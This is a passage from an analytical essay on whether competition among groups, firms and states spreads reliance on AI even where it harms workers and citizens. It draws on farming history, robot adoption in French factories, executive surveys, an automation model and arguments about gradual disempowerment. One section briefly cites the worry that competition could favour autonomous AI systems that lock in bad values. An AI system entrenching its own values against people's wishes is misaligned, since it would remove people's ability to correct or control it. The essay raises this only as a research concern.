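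Kovaka and colleagues use the private stores at Çatalhöyük as evidence that individual incentives were enough for farming to spread, and they cite Bowles and Choi's model of farming and property in support. But in that model, individuals have an incentive to farm only because the rest of the group respects their property. A household's private store may therefore be evidence of both individual incentives and a shared rule that makes them possible.

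Biological markets also depend partly on the group. A potter gains from the size of a town of 500 whether or not she helped make it large, and she may make an individual choice to move there for that reason. The town may then grow because people arrive, without its residents having more surviving children than anyone else. Sheskin and colleagues could be right about why people joined large societies even if competition between those societies determined which ones lasted.

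Individual reproduction may therefore have spread farming while group selection spread some of the rules that made dense farming villages workable. Ancient DNA and studies of living women support the first claim well for most of Europe. The second is plausible, but showing it would take evidence that villages with different rules stood near each other for generations and that the ones with better rules grew faster. Archaeologists rarely have such evidence.

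### Objections to cultural group selection

Kovaka and colleagues doubt that human groups are separate enough for selection to act on them as units, because people marry out and move away, and villages split and merge. Defenders reply that newcomers often adopt local customs, which helps preserve the differences between groups. Suppose everyone in one village respects other people's food stores and nobody in the next does, and each generation a tenth of each village moves to the other. If the migrants keep their old habits, the difference between the villages halves in about three generations. If nine in ten adopt the local custom, this takes about 34 generations, or more than 800 years.

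The reply works only if conformity was that strong, and nobody has measured it for the Neolithic. Ancient DNA suggests that farmers and foragers mixed little at first, but it doesn't show how much farming villages mixed with each other. Selection for better rules among farmers would have depended on the differences between those villages.

Krasnow argues that human psychology is enough to explain why separate peoples formed similar societies after taking up farming. People everywhere can recognise kin, form alliances, trade and spot free riders, and these abilities are older than farming. People who shared them responded to similar circumstances in similar ways. This is a good answer to Gowdy and Krall's argument from parallels between distant civilisations. It is less effective when neighbouring groups in the same environment have different customs, because a psychology that everyone shares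 can't by itself explain the difference.

Some critics object to calling the process selection at all. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that writers on culture often measure a group's success by its size, wealth or power rather than by how many copies of itself it leaves. He adds that new customs aren't random, as genetic mutations are, because people design them. Defenders can answer that selection needs only lasting differences that affect which groups grow, whatever their source. But deliberate design does limit how much selection explains. If a council adopts a grain store because its members foresee a famine, and the store then saves the village, the council's foresight explains most of the design, and selection explains only why the villages with stores survived.

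A custom can also serve a few powerful members at the expense of the rest, as Levine's account of elites suggests, and such exploitation may look like sacrifice for the group. Both explanations can be true, though, because rulers may use what they take from their people to conquer their neighbours, as the rulers of Qin did.

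## Does competition among firms favour reliance on AI whatever it does for their workers?

In some ways firms are better candidates for group selection than Neolithic villages were. Many sell similar goods in the same market, they work in different ways, and some fail every year. Van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009), in *A Group Selection Perspective on Economic Behavior, Institutions and Organizations*, think firms can count as groups, although economists usually treat each firm as a single individual.

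Reliance on AI can spread the way farming may have spread only if firms that rely on it outgrow firms that don't, and if firms adopt it even where it leaves their workers worse off. Evidence of faster growth doesn't establish the second condition, because a technology that makes firms grow may also benefit their workers, as the new snare benefited Darwin's imaginary tribe.

### What counts as growth

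Firms differ in their habits, such as whom they hire, how they set prices and which tasks they give to software. These habits last because new employees learn them from existing ones. They also spread from firm to firm, because managers take methods with them when they change jobs, and a company that buys a rival often imposes its own way of working.

A bankrupt firm has clearly failed, but a firm that disappears in a takeover may have been failing, or it may have been so successful that a larger company paid a high price for it. Counting the firms that disappear therefore isn't a reliable way to find out which practices competition favours.

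Growth is also ambiguous, because a firm's sales can rise while its workforce shrinks. If that happened at many firms that rely on AI, those firms would make a rising share of the economy's sales while employing a falling share of its workers.

Selection also needs lasting differences between firms. Most firms in recent surveys already use some AI, and any firm can subscribe to the same chatbot as a competitor. How far a firm has reorganised its work around AI is harder for rivals to see and copy, just as the lobster gangs' bookkeeping is harder to see and copy than their radio antennas.

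### Robots in French factories

Industrial robots are a useful precedent because researchers have tracked both the firms that bought them and those firms' competitors. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) identified 598 firms that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 in a sample of 55,390 French manufacturers. These buyers were 1 per cent of the firms but had 20 per cent of the jobs.

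Over the five years, the buyers' value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of materials and services from other firms) rose by about 20 per cent relative to similar firms in the same industry and area. Their total hours of work rose by about 11 per cent. But the share of value added that went to wages and other labour costs fell by 4.3 percentage points.

A 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5 per cent fall in the firm's own hours of work. Its value added fell by 2.1 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Across an industry, the sample's average level of adoption was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment. Growth at adopting firms added 0.7 per cent, while losses at their competitors subtracted 3.9 per cent. These figures exclude any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

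This looks like selection among firms, but the robots may not have caused all of it. Large firms bought most of them. About 13 per cent of firms in the top 1 per cent of their industry by sales adopted robots, and almost none in the bottom fifth did. Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for firms' initial size and productivity, but they acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to adopt. For example, a manufacturer that has just won a big contract may buy robots and hire people to fulfil it. Its competitors have lost that contract whether or not it buys robots, so their losses don't establish that robots were the cause.

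If robots caused the whole difference, they gave adopters a growth advantage of about 4 per cent a year in value added, or closer to 2 per cent when larger firms counted for more in the average. Both figures are far above the 0.45 per cent in the farming example. But if adopters began with 20 per cent of an industry's value added and no other firm bought a robot, they would need about 68 years to reach 80 per cent at the faster rate and about 147 years at the slower one. So if a technology takes over an industry within a decade or two, most of the change must come from existing firms adopting it.

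The French figures on labour's share of value added show the same thing. In manufacturing as a whole it fell by 0.93 points over the five years, although it rose in the average firm. The Price equation allows for both, because a change inside a few large firms can outweigh the opposite change in thousands of small ones. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute 2.81 points of decline to robot buyers already being large when they reduced labour's share, and only 0.14 points to their expansion while they did so. These add up to more than 0.93 because increases elsewhere offset part of them. Over the five years, decisions inside firms that were already large therefore contributed about twenty times as much to the decline as those firms' faster growth.

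### Have firms that use AI grown faster?

So far there is little sign that AI has given firms that use it a similar advantage. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these executives, 89 per cent reported that AI had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, which the survey measured as the volume of sales per employee. The average reported gain over those three years was 0.29 per cent.

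The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and reducing employment by 0.7 per cent. Even if the entire gain in output went to the two-fifths of firms that expect AI to change their productivity, it would make those firms grow only about 0.7 per cent a year faster, well below the advantage of the French robot buyers.

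Larger and more productive British firms were more likely to use AI, as were those whose productivity had grown faster in 2025. As with robots, these firms may have been successful before they adopted the technology. Investors expected some firms to benefit from AI. Firms whose employees did work that AI could affect gained about 5 per cent in value relative to others in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to research that Yotzov and colleagues cite. But those gains reflected expected growth, and the executives' answers suggest that little of it had arrived three years later.

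An average can also miss the firms that matter most for selection. Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent, so a firm that had doubled its productivity would look the same as one that had gained 8 per cent. They also surveyed existing firms, so their sample excludes future start-ups with few staff and a lot of AI, as well as firms that such rivals have already put out of business. The survey was also too early to measure any effect of AI systems that appeared during 2026.

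The consultancy McKinsey asked a similar question a few months later. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 37 per cent of 1,719 respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6 per cent called the effect significant and attributed at least 5 per cent of these earnings to AI. McKinsey sells advice on how to use AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

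AI can give firms a competitive advantage even if their earnings stay flat. Suppose every firm in an industry spends $90 to make something it sells for $100. AI cuts the cost to $81, and competition pushes the price down to $91. Firms that use AI still earn $10 on each sale and would truthfully report that it hadn't raised their earnings. A firm that refused to use AI would earn only $1. Selection against such firms would be strong, even though customers would have received the whole gain.

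But this can't explain why sales per employee didn't change. If AI had cut costs by replacing labour, or had allowed the same people to produce more, the volume of sales per employee should have risen even if prices fell. Nine in ten executives saw no such rise. The evidence up to early 2026 therefore suggests that most firms had gained little from AI that could help them outgrow their competitors.

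Individual workers report much larger gains. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents felt that AI had made them more productive. Some may be wrong, but it is also possible for time saved on one task to have little effect on the firm's sales. If writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to bring a program to market, and AI halves it, the whole process becomes only a tenth shorter, because testing, legal approval and finding customers take as long as before. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the firms with the largest gains differ from others in that they redesigned how they work instead of adding AI to the existing routine. If the redesign produces the gains, they may take years to appear, and rivals may find them hard to copy.

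### What AI has done for workers

More than 90 per cent of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had not affected how many people they employed. Forecasts of job losses have so far been too high. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year, but only 14 per cent reported a reduction in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 39 per cent expected a reduction over the next year.

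In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and also found little evidence of a near-term fall in overall employment. But routine clerical jobs were declining, and relative demand for skilled technical workers was rising. Larger companies expected to cut staff and smaller ones expected to add a few, so AI's effect on a worker may depend heavily on the employer.

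Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate from American payroll data that generative AI had reduced employment among people aged 22 to 25 by 16 per cent in the most exposed occupations, relative to other workers. The estimate accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales, but is less able to rule out other changes that affected the same occupations. For example, many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them, which could produce a similar pattern without AI. By contrast, evidence from Denmark up to 2024 shows effects of AI chatbots on earnings and employment close to zero.

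Freelancers are more exposed than employees, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a finding that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT was introduced. Other research on freelance work found that demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent while demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent. A translator can't easily become a machine-learning programmer, so the new work probably went mostly to other people.

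For people who keep their jobs, the reported effects are mixed. About half of McKinsey's respondents said that AI helped them develop new skills and make better decisions, and respondents also named employee satisfaction among the benefits to their organisations. But 47 per cent of midlevel managers and staff without management duties reported at least one bad effect, such as stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers. The people who decide whether a firm relies on AI are therefore less likely to report harm from it than those who work under them, whereas early farming households had to do the extra work created by their own planting decisions.

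There is little evidence that much of the gain has gone to workers as higher pay. In the French factories, robot buyers' value added per hour rose by about 9.5 per cent relative to other firms, but hourly wages rose by only 0.9 per cent. The wage gain disappeared when the estimate gave larger firms more weight. Industrial robots replace different work from chatbots, so the gain from AI may be divided differently. But those factories grew quickly and hired more people while hardly raising hourly pay, so fast growth at a firm doesn't guarantee higher pay.

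None of this shows that firms adopt AI regardless of what it does for workers. To test that, researchers would have to check whether firms where AI makes work better adopt it at the same rate as otherwise similar firms where it makes work worse. The surveys describe the average effect, which was small up to early 2026, and leave out people who lost their jobs and didn't find new ones.

### Why firms might automate too much

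Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms will automate more than is good for either their workers or their owners. When a firm replaces workers, it keeps all of the savings in wages, but those workers then have less to spend, and the firm's rivals bear part of the resulting loss in sales.

In the model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Three quantities determine the outcome:

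- s, the wage for a task minus the cost of having AI do it
- ℓ, the spending in the industry that disappears when a worker loses that wage
- k, which measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on to less suitable tasks

A firm that acts alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If all the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would automate (s − ℓ)/k.

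Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and AI can do the same task for $30, which saves $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and those who lose their jobs replace 30 per cent of their lost wages from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. Switching the first task to AI is almost free, but the cost rises steadily to $100 for the last task.

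With seven firms in the industry, each bears only $5 of the $35. A firm keeps automating until switching one more task costs $65, so it automates 65 per cent of its tasks. If the seven firms acted as one, they would stop at 35 per cent.

| | Tasks automated | Change in owners' daily profit, per original job | Workers' daily income, per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | $0 | $100.00 |
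| Firms choose together | 35% | +$6.13 | $75.50 |
| Each firm chooses alone | 65% | +$1.63 | $54.50 |

Owners and workers both do better when the firms choose together. But each firm earns $4.50 more per job by automating to 65 per cent rather than 35, whether the other six choose 65 or 35. If the others go to 65 per cent, it gains $1.63 per job by doing the same and loses $2.88 by staying at 35. If the others stay at 35 per cent, it gains $10.63 by going to 65 and $6.13 by staying. A firm therefore has no financial reason to hold back, even if it knows exactly what will happen. Rowthorn and Seabright's farmers faced the same kind of dilemma.

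More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent, because it would bear the whole loss in sales. Two firms would go to 52.5 per cent, and a very large number of firms would approach 70 per cent. AI that produces more per task than a human widens the gap further, because each firm hopes to take sales from the others. Since the firms are identical, they all expand equally and none gains market share.

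Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also ask which policies would help. A tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate, because the level of automation that maximises profit before the tax also maximises it afterwards. An equal payment to everyone would raise living standards but wouldn't change a firm's gain from automating one more task. A tax of $30 on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on the other six firms, would bring automation down to 35 per cent.

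The table shows, however, that 35 per cent is best only for the owners. Workers would have $100 without automation, but only $75.50 even when the firms cooperate. With these numbers, someone who valued a dollar of workers' income half as much as a dollar of profit would prefer no automation.

The model also has features that make the harm look larger. It measures incomes in money, but firms produce as much as before and sell it at lower prices. People who still have wages can buy more of the industry's goods with each dollar, so living standards fall by less than the table suggests. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, firms would automate 61 per cent of their tasks instead of 65, which is still far above 35. Owners' spending in other industries could support jobs there, although layoffs in those industries could reduce sales in this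 one.

The result depends most on what happens to people who lose their jobs. If they quickly found work at the same pay, firms would automate as much as was best for firms as a whole. If they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, but they describe their result as a vulnerability and don't claim that it has caused a crisis. In a crisis, they would expect profits to fall at the same time as mass layoffs, and they think that would take larger job losses than any so far. The French rivals' losses aren't a good test, because the study compared firms within the same industry. It could detect customers moving between firms but not a fall in everyone's sales.

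The model contains no selection among firms, since they all start the same, make the same choice and end up the same size. It explains how reliance on AI could become universal without any firm outgrowing another. In the formula for how much each firm automates, workers matter only as customers. If the people who lost their jobs had never bought the industry's goods, ℓ would be zero, and firms would automate 70 per cent of their tasks however badly off those people were.

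### Can workers leave and customers refuse?

Unlike the firms in the model, real firms have to attract workers, who can usually quit a job they dislike. A farmer who left an early village gave up a house, fields and stored grain, and might have found all the good land nearby already taken, whereas an office worker who resigns keeps her savings and skills. If AI makes her job unpleasant, her employer may have to pay her more or lose her to a rival that treats people better.

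Workers' threat to leave deters some uses of AI better than others. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each earn $100 a day. AI would let them produce an extra $500 of goods a day in total, but would make the work so much more tiring that each would want another $10 a day to stay. The firm would pay $1,000 to gain $500, so it has good reason not to adopt AI. Now suppose that AI could instead replace 40 workers for $30 a day each, which would save $2,800 a day. If the other 60 demanded $10 more to stay, that would cost only $600, so the firm would go ahead unless switching to AI cost more than the remaining $2,200 a day.

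A firm that wants fewer workers may even welcome resignations. British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Graduates who aren't hired can't bargain by threatening to quit. Neither can workers at an adopting firm's competitors, since the adopting firm doesn't employ them and has no reason to bargain with them.

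Workers may also not see the need to bargain. In the United States, employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent over three years, while executives expected AI to reduce it by 1.2 per cent.

Still, bargaining could matter more than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest. They show that severance pay can close the gap between how much firms automate and what would maximise their joint profit only if severance, together with new work or benefits, replaces all of the lost income. But workers may care more about how much the firms automate than about that gap. In the seven-firm example, severance worth $20 a day for each lost job would reduce automation from 65 per cent of tasks to 46 per cent. Workers would need enough power to obtain it, though, and that depends on how much the firm needs them. Hazra and colleagues cite the related argument that people lose influence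 over institutions that no longer depend on their labour.

Customers have less reason to refuse. In the French data, exporters that adopted robots lowered their prices. People may avoid a company whose chatbot can't solve their problem, but they seldom know whether AI checked an invoice or wrote the software behind a website. Business customers are already turning some suppliers away, but often because AI lets them do the work themselves. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools.

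Leaving also helps workers only if other employers offer a different kind of work. If one bank in ten relies heavily on AI, a clerk who dislikes working that way can try the other nine, and the bank may have to change. But if nine in ten do, most job offers will be for the same kind of work. A farmer faced a similar problem if everyone in the next village farmed too.

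## Does competition among states favour reliance on AI whatever it does for their citizens?

States, unlike firms, can compete by taking land and resources from each other by force. It is also harder for citizens to leave a country because they dislike how its government uses AI than for workers to leave an employer for the same reason, since citizens need another country to let them in. If competition between states is still strong, it could therefore spread reliance on AI even where this leaves citizens worse off.

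### How competition limits choice

Allan Dafoe, who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published an argument of this kind in 2015. His subject was technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own course and shapes society. He explained the argument again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Opponents of determinism often say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe accepts this but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

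Many groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. In time, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody prefers the new way of life. Dafoe counts farming among the trends that people's wishes can't explain.

Dafoe describes selection as acting at several levels. A few people can choose a tool because it suits their tastes or beliefs. But a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it has to compete economically, and eventually it faces military competition too. Dafoe places the environment above economic and military competition, because a society can beat all its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on.

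Dafoe's main example is Japan. For about two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms, and he says they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan's choice to restrict firearms had lasted until a stronger power overturned it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the sea helped it last, and that a people on the Asian steppe could not have ignored its neighbours for so long.

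Japan changed under threat, but no other people replaced the Japanese, so this was adoption rather than group selection in the narrower sense. The change helped some Japanese and hurt others. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that the most skilled swordsmen in the world were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The samurai lost their place in society, and the state began using peasants as soldiers.

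Dafoe's other example, Britain's electricity supply, is weaker. The historian Thomas Hughes described how Britain kept small local power plants, which suited its preference for local control, until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War. But in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid, so the cost of local power mattered well before the war. Cheaper electricity also benefited the people who used it, so the case doesn't show that competition can spread something harmful.

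### What people can still decide

Social constructivists object that people's interests and ideas shape every technology. They study particular inventions closely and find rival visions, dead ends and arguments. In the early days of the bicycle, for example, nobody knew what form it would take. They also worry that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from asking for anything different. Dotson (2015) says the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism is well recognised, and asks how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable.

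Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, depending on the scale. Scholars who study a few people over a few years mostly find decisions, while those who study whole societies over centuries mostly find trends. He compares this to the study of water, where wind explains the ripples and the Moon explains the tides. It would be a mistake to dismiss the Moon because it has no visible effect on a ripple. War is likewise rare in any one place and year but common over centuries.

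His argument is therefore strongest over long periods, for technologies that give a large advantage, and for groups that their rivals can reach. Even then, competition leaves much undecided. Perry's ships put Japan under pressure to industrialise, but Japanese factions fought over how to respond and settled on a restored emperor. If its rivals use AI to attack its computer networks, a government today might have little choice about using AI to defend them, but it wouldn't have to let AI decide who gets a disability pension.

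Competition can also work through people's expectations. A government can imagine losing a war and change course before it fights one, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of risking a crash. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection". It helps explain why states that haven't fought for decades still worry about falling behind. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a minister who says that rivals leave her no choice may be right, mistaken or looking for an excuse, and she might choose the same policy in all three cases.

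### Value erosion

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) describes how competition might lead groups to sacrifice things people value, which he calls "value erosion". In a race to build advanced AI, for example, each developer has a reason to cut corners on safety if safety work slows it down. The same applies to anything else people value that makes a group less competitive. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. He fears that in the long run it could favour countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

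It would be hard to blame anyone in particular. Dafoe points out that the combustion engine led to urban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change, although no single person or group caused them through malice or neglect.

Value erosion happens only if protecting a value makes a state less competitive, and by enough to matter. Suppose strict privacy laws lower a country's economic growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. After fifty years its economy is about 9 per cent smaller than it would have been, which many voters might accept. Some things people value also make a state stronger. Honest courts and good schools, for example, help an economy grow, so competition has tended to favour them. They would be at risk if a new technology let a state do just as well without them.

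### Why states have needed their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that competition among states favours reliance on AI whatever it does for their citizens. They argue that modern states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and that this dependence may matter even more than elections. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to give ordinary people political rights. Even dictators need police who will obey orders, so they can't do too much harm to the population that the police come from.

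AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from what they produce. If they also patrol the streets and fight, a government no longer has to worry that its police and soldiers will refuse an order. Better surveillance might also let it stop a protest before many people have joined.

Suppose a government cares only about its revenue and taxes income at 25 per cent. A year of schooling costs it $5,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by $30,000. Ignoring interest, the government gets back $7,500 in tax, so it funds the schooling. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $10,000, the government gets back only $2,500 and stops funding it, even though the schooling is still worth more to the pupil than it costs.

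Carvalho similarly argues that if output, innovation and military power no longer depend on the size of a country's population, elites will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as a "tail risk", an outcome that may be unlikely but would be very bad.

Governments care about more than revenue. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions for people who have stopped working and will never fight. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes protect pensioners, and that workers and soldiers won the right to vote when the state needed them. But if so, rights can outlast the need that produced them, at least for a time. Nobody knows for how long, because no state has ever been able to do without its people. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to judge how much the state's dependence on its people matters. The closest thing to a test comes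 from states that depend on oil revenue.

### Oil states as a partial test

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing what its citizens produce, so its rulers have little financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect income from AI to have the same effect.

One of Drago and Laine's examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is poor evidence for their argument, because those minerals are still in the ground and bring in no revenue. The World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames Congo's troubles on conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

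They also quote a much better comparison, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. Between 1995 and 2014 both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell by 94 per cent, from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell by 59 per cent, from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

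Eibl and Hertog think such rulers put staying in power first and choose policies according to what they see as threats to it. Oil removes the financial reason to look after people but leaves the political one, which is strong enough in some countries, but not all, for rulers to pay for hospitals.

Norway is another problem for a simple version of the argument. It gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, close to the third that Congo gets from mining, yet its people are among the best off in the world. Norway had a working democracy long before it found oil. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when other states' revenues look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia and Congo. But because Norway and Congo both fit that description, citizens can't use it to predict whether their state will provide good schools or none.

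Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace. It also has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI doesn't run out, and it might eventually do the work of the officials and guards. A ruler in Oman's position who had no reason to fear a revolt would then have neither a financial nor a political reason to build hospitals. This concern is reasonable, but we can't confirm it from oil states, because all of them have relied on human soldiers and police.

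Oil states also do not fit the selection argument. Countries with abundant resources tend to grow more slowly than countries with varied economies, according to Drago and Laine. Neglecting people has therefore been a handicap in economic competition, even if it has been good for rulers. Competition would favour neglect only if a state could neglect its people and still outgrow its rivals.

### Groups that can grow without more members

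The main difference between AI and farming may be that AI could let a state double its output and its armed force without adding any citizens. A farming village that wanted twice as many harvesters or defenders had to raise more children or attract newcomers, so it couldn't treat its people so badly that its population shrank.

That removes limits on both how badly and how well people can live. In a Malthusian economy, the children who survive because of a better crop eventually eat the additional food. If AI doubles a country's output and its population stays the same, there is twice as much for each person, and population growth doesn't later use up the gain. Citizens' prospects are therefore less certain than early farmers' were. They could end up far better or far worse off, depending on who controls what the AI systems produce.

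Early farmers had some protection here, because in many villages the people who grew the grain also stored it. Citizens whose work nobody needs would have to rely on their savings, their votes and the law. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution has a drawback, because a government that pays its citizens and no longer depends on them for taxes gains power over them.

Competition could make the worse outcome for citizens more likely. In Levine and Modica's model, conflict favours the society with the largest surplus after it has fed and paid its people. For example, two states that have automated almost everything might start with the same output, with one spending 40 per cent of it on its citizens, the other spending 10 per cent, and both investing the rest. If every $100 of investment adds $5 a year to output, the first economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the second by 4.5 per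 cent. After about 48 years, the second is twice as large as the first.

Generosity is so expensive in this example because citizens contribute nothing. Suppose instead that the first state's spending makes its people healthier and better educated, and that they make its investments more useful. If each $100 invested then adds $7.50, both economies grow at 4.5 per cent, but people in the generous state live much better. The danger therefore depends on how completely AI replaces people. A state that still needs many of them would lose some growth by treating them badly.

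States may need their citizens for a long time. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the balance of power between the United States and China will depend on how well each spreads AI through its whole economy over many decades, according to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book. Spreading a technology that widely has usually required many people who know how to use it. If AI is similar, competition would reward states for good technical colleges as well as large data centres. But it might not reward them for the colleges if AI systems learn to install and manage themselves.

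### Is rivalry driving adoption?

There is some historical evidence that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among them. Changes in the balance of power came before changes in the speed of adoption. Governments also did more to promote new technology when they worried about rising international competition.

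This fits Dafoe's argument well but supports only half of the claim about AI. Over the same two centuries, people in most countries came to live longer and earn more, so the technologies that rivalry helped to spread did not, on the whole, make citizens worse off. The finding's implications for AI are also unclear, because China's rise has made power in the world less concentrated, but power over AI itself may be very concentrated if only two countries can build the most advanced systems.

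American politicians talk about AI partly in terms of rivalry with other countries. Drago and Laine report that the top recommendation of a congressional commission on China in 2024 was a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. In January 2025 President Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. But the commission only recommended its programme, and companies have their own reasons to build data centres. A country can also race to build AI without handing over much of its government or army to it.

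The clearest pressure to rely on AI comes from war. Carvalho lists automated weapons among the ways AI is already changing how armies fight. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. An army whose drones need a radio link is at a disadvantage once the enemy learns to jam it, whatever its generals think about autonomous weapons. The weapons one side builds to protect itself make the other side less safe, as they do among the farmers Rowthorn and Seabright describe.

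In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe compare AI to electricity, which has uses almost everywhere and keeps improving, and think AI could plausibly transform armed forces as a whole. They say military scholars too often treat it as a narrow advance, like the aircraft carrier. An army that depended on AI for supplies, repairs and planning would find AI much harder to give up than one that used it in a single kind of missile.

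Governments don't always adopt AI in response to foreign rivals, though. Kulveit and colleagues list two other motives. AI could make administration cheaper, and it could replace officials who might take bribes, build up power of their own or object to orders. A government might want to replace such officials even if it had no foreign enemies. If it then told its citizens that competition had forced it to adopt AI, they would have good reason to doubt it.

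### States rarely disappear

Selection by replacement requires losing states to disappear, and states now seldom do. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is one of the few cases since the Second World War in which one state took over another and kept it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia disappeared because they broke up into smaller states, and no rival took their land.

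At this rate, replacement would be very slow. Suppose that one in every 200 states that hold back from AI is conquered in each 25-year generation, that states which rely on AI never are, and that the survivors replace the conquered states in proportion to their numbers. Reliance on AI would then take about 22,000 years to spread from 10 per cent of states to 90 per cent. The same calculation gave about 550 years for the clans of the Mae Enga in New Guinea.

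If reliance on AI spreads among states within decades, then, it will be because governments adopt it. They may do so out of fear, and the fear may be justified, since even a state that survives can lose territory, trade or influence. Conquest could also become more common again, particularly if AI gives attackers a large advantage. But a government that adopts AI out of fear is still making a choice, and it can weigh what it might lose abroad against what its citizens might lose at home.

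Some states can stay out of military competition and survive. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has since relied on treaties and other countries' forces. A small country might likewise do without military AI, as long as its protectors had it. The United States and China have no such protectors, so a similar choice by either would depend much more on what the other did.

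## What changes when adoption takes years instead of millennia?

Farming took more than 3,000 years to cross Europe, so few people can have seen it spread far in their lifetimes. AI is spreading far faster. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI figures listed in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The number of users more than tripled in the year to October 2025 but rose by only about half in the following year.

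AI is being adopted over years, so groups that use it have had little time to outgrow groups that don't. Whatever is spreading it may not favour the same technologies that competition between groups would favour.

### Trying AI and relying on it

Most people who use ChatGPT could stop tomorrow without losing much. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports just over 100 million paying customers, about one for every twelve weekly users.

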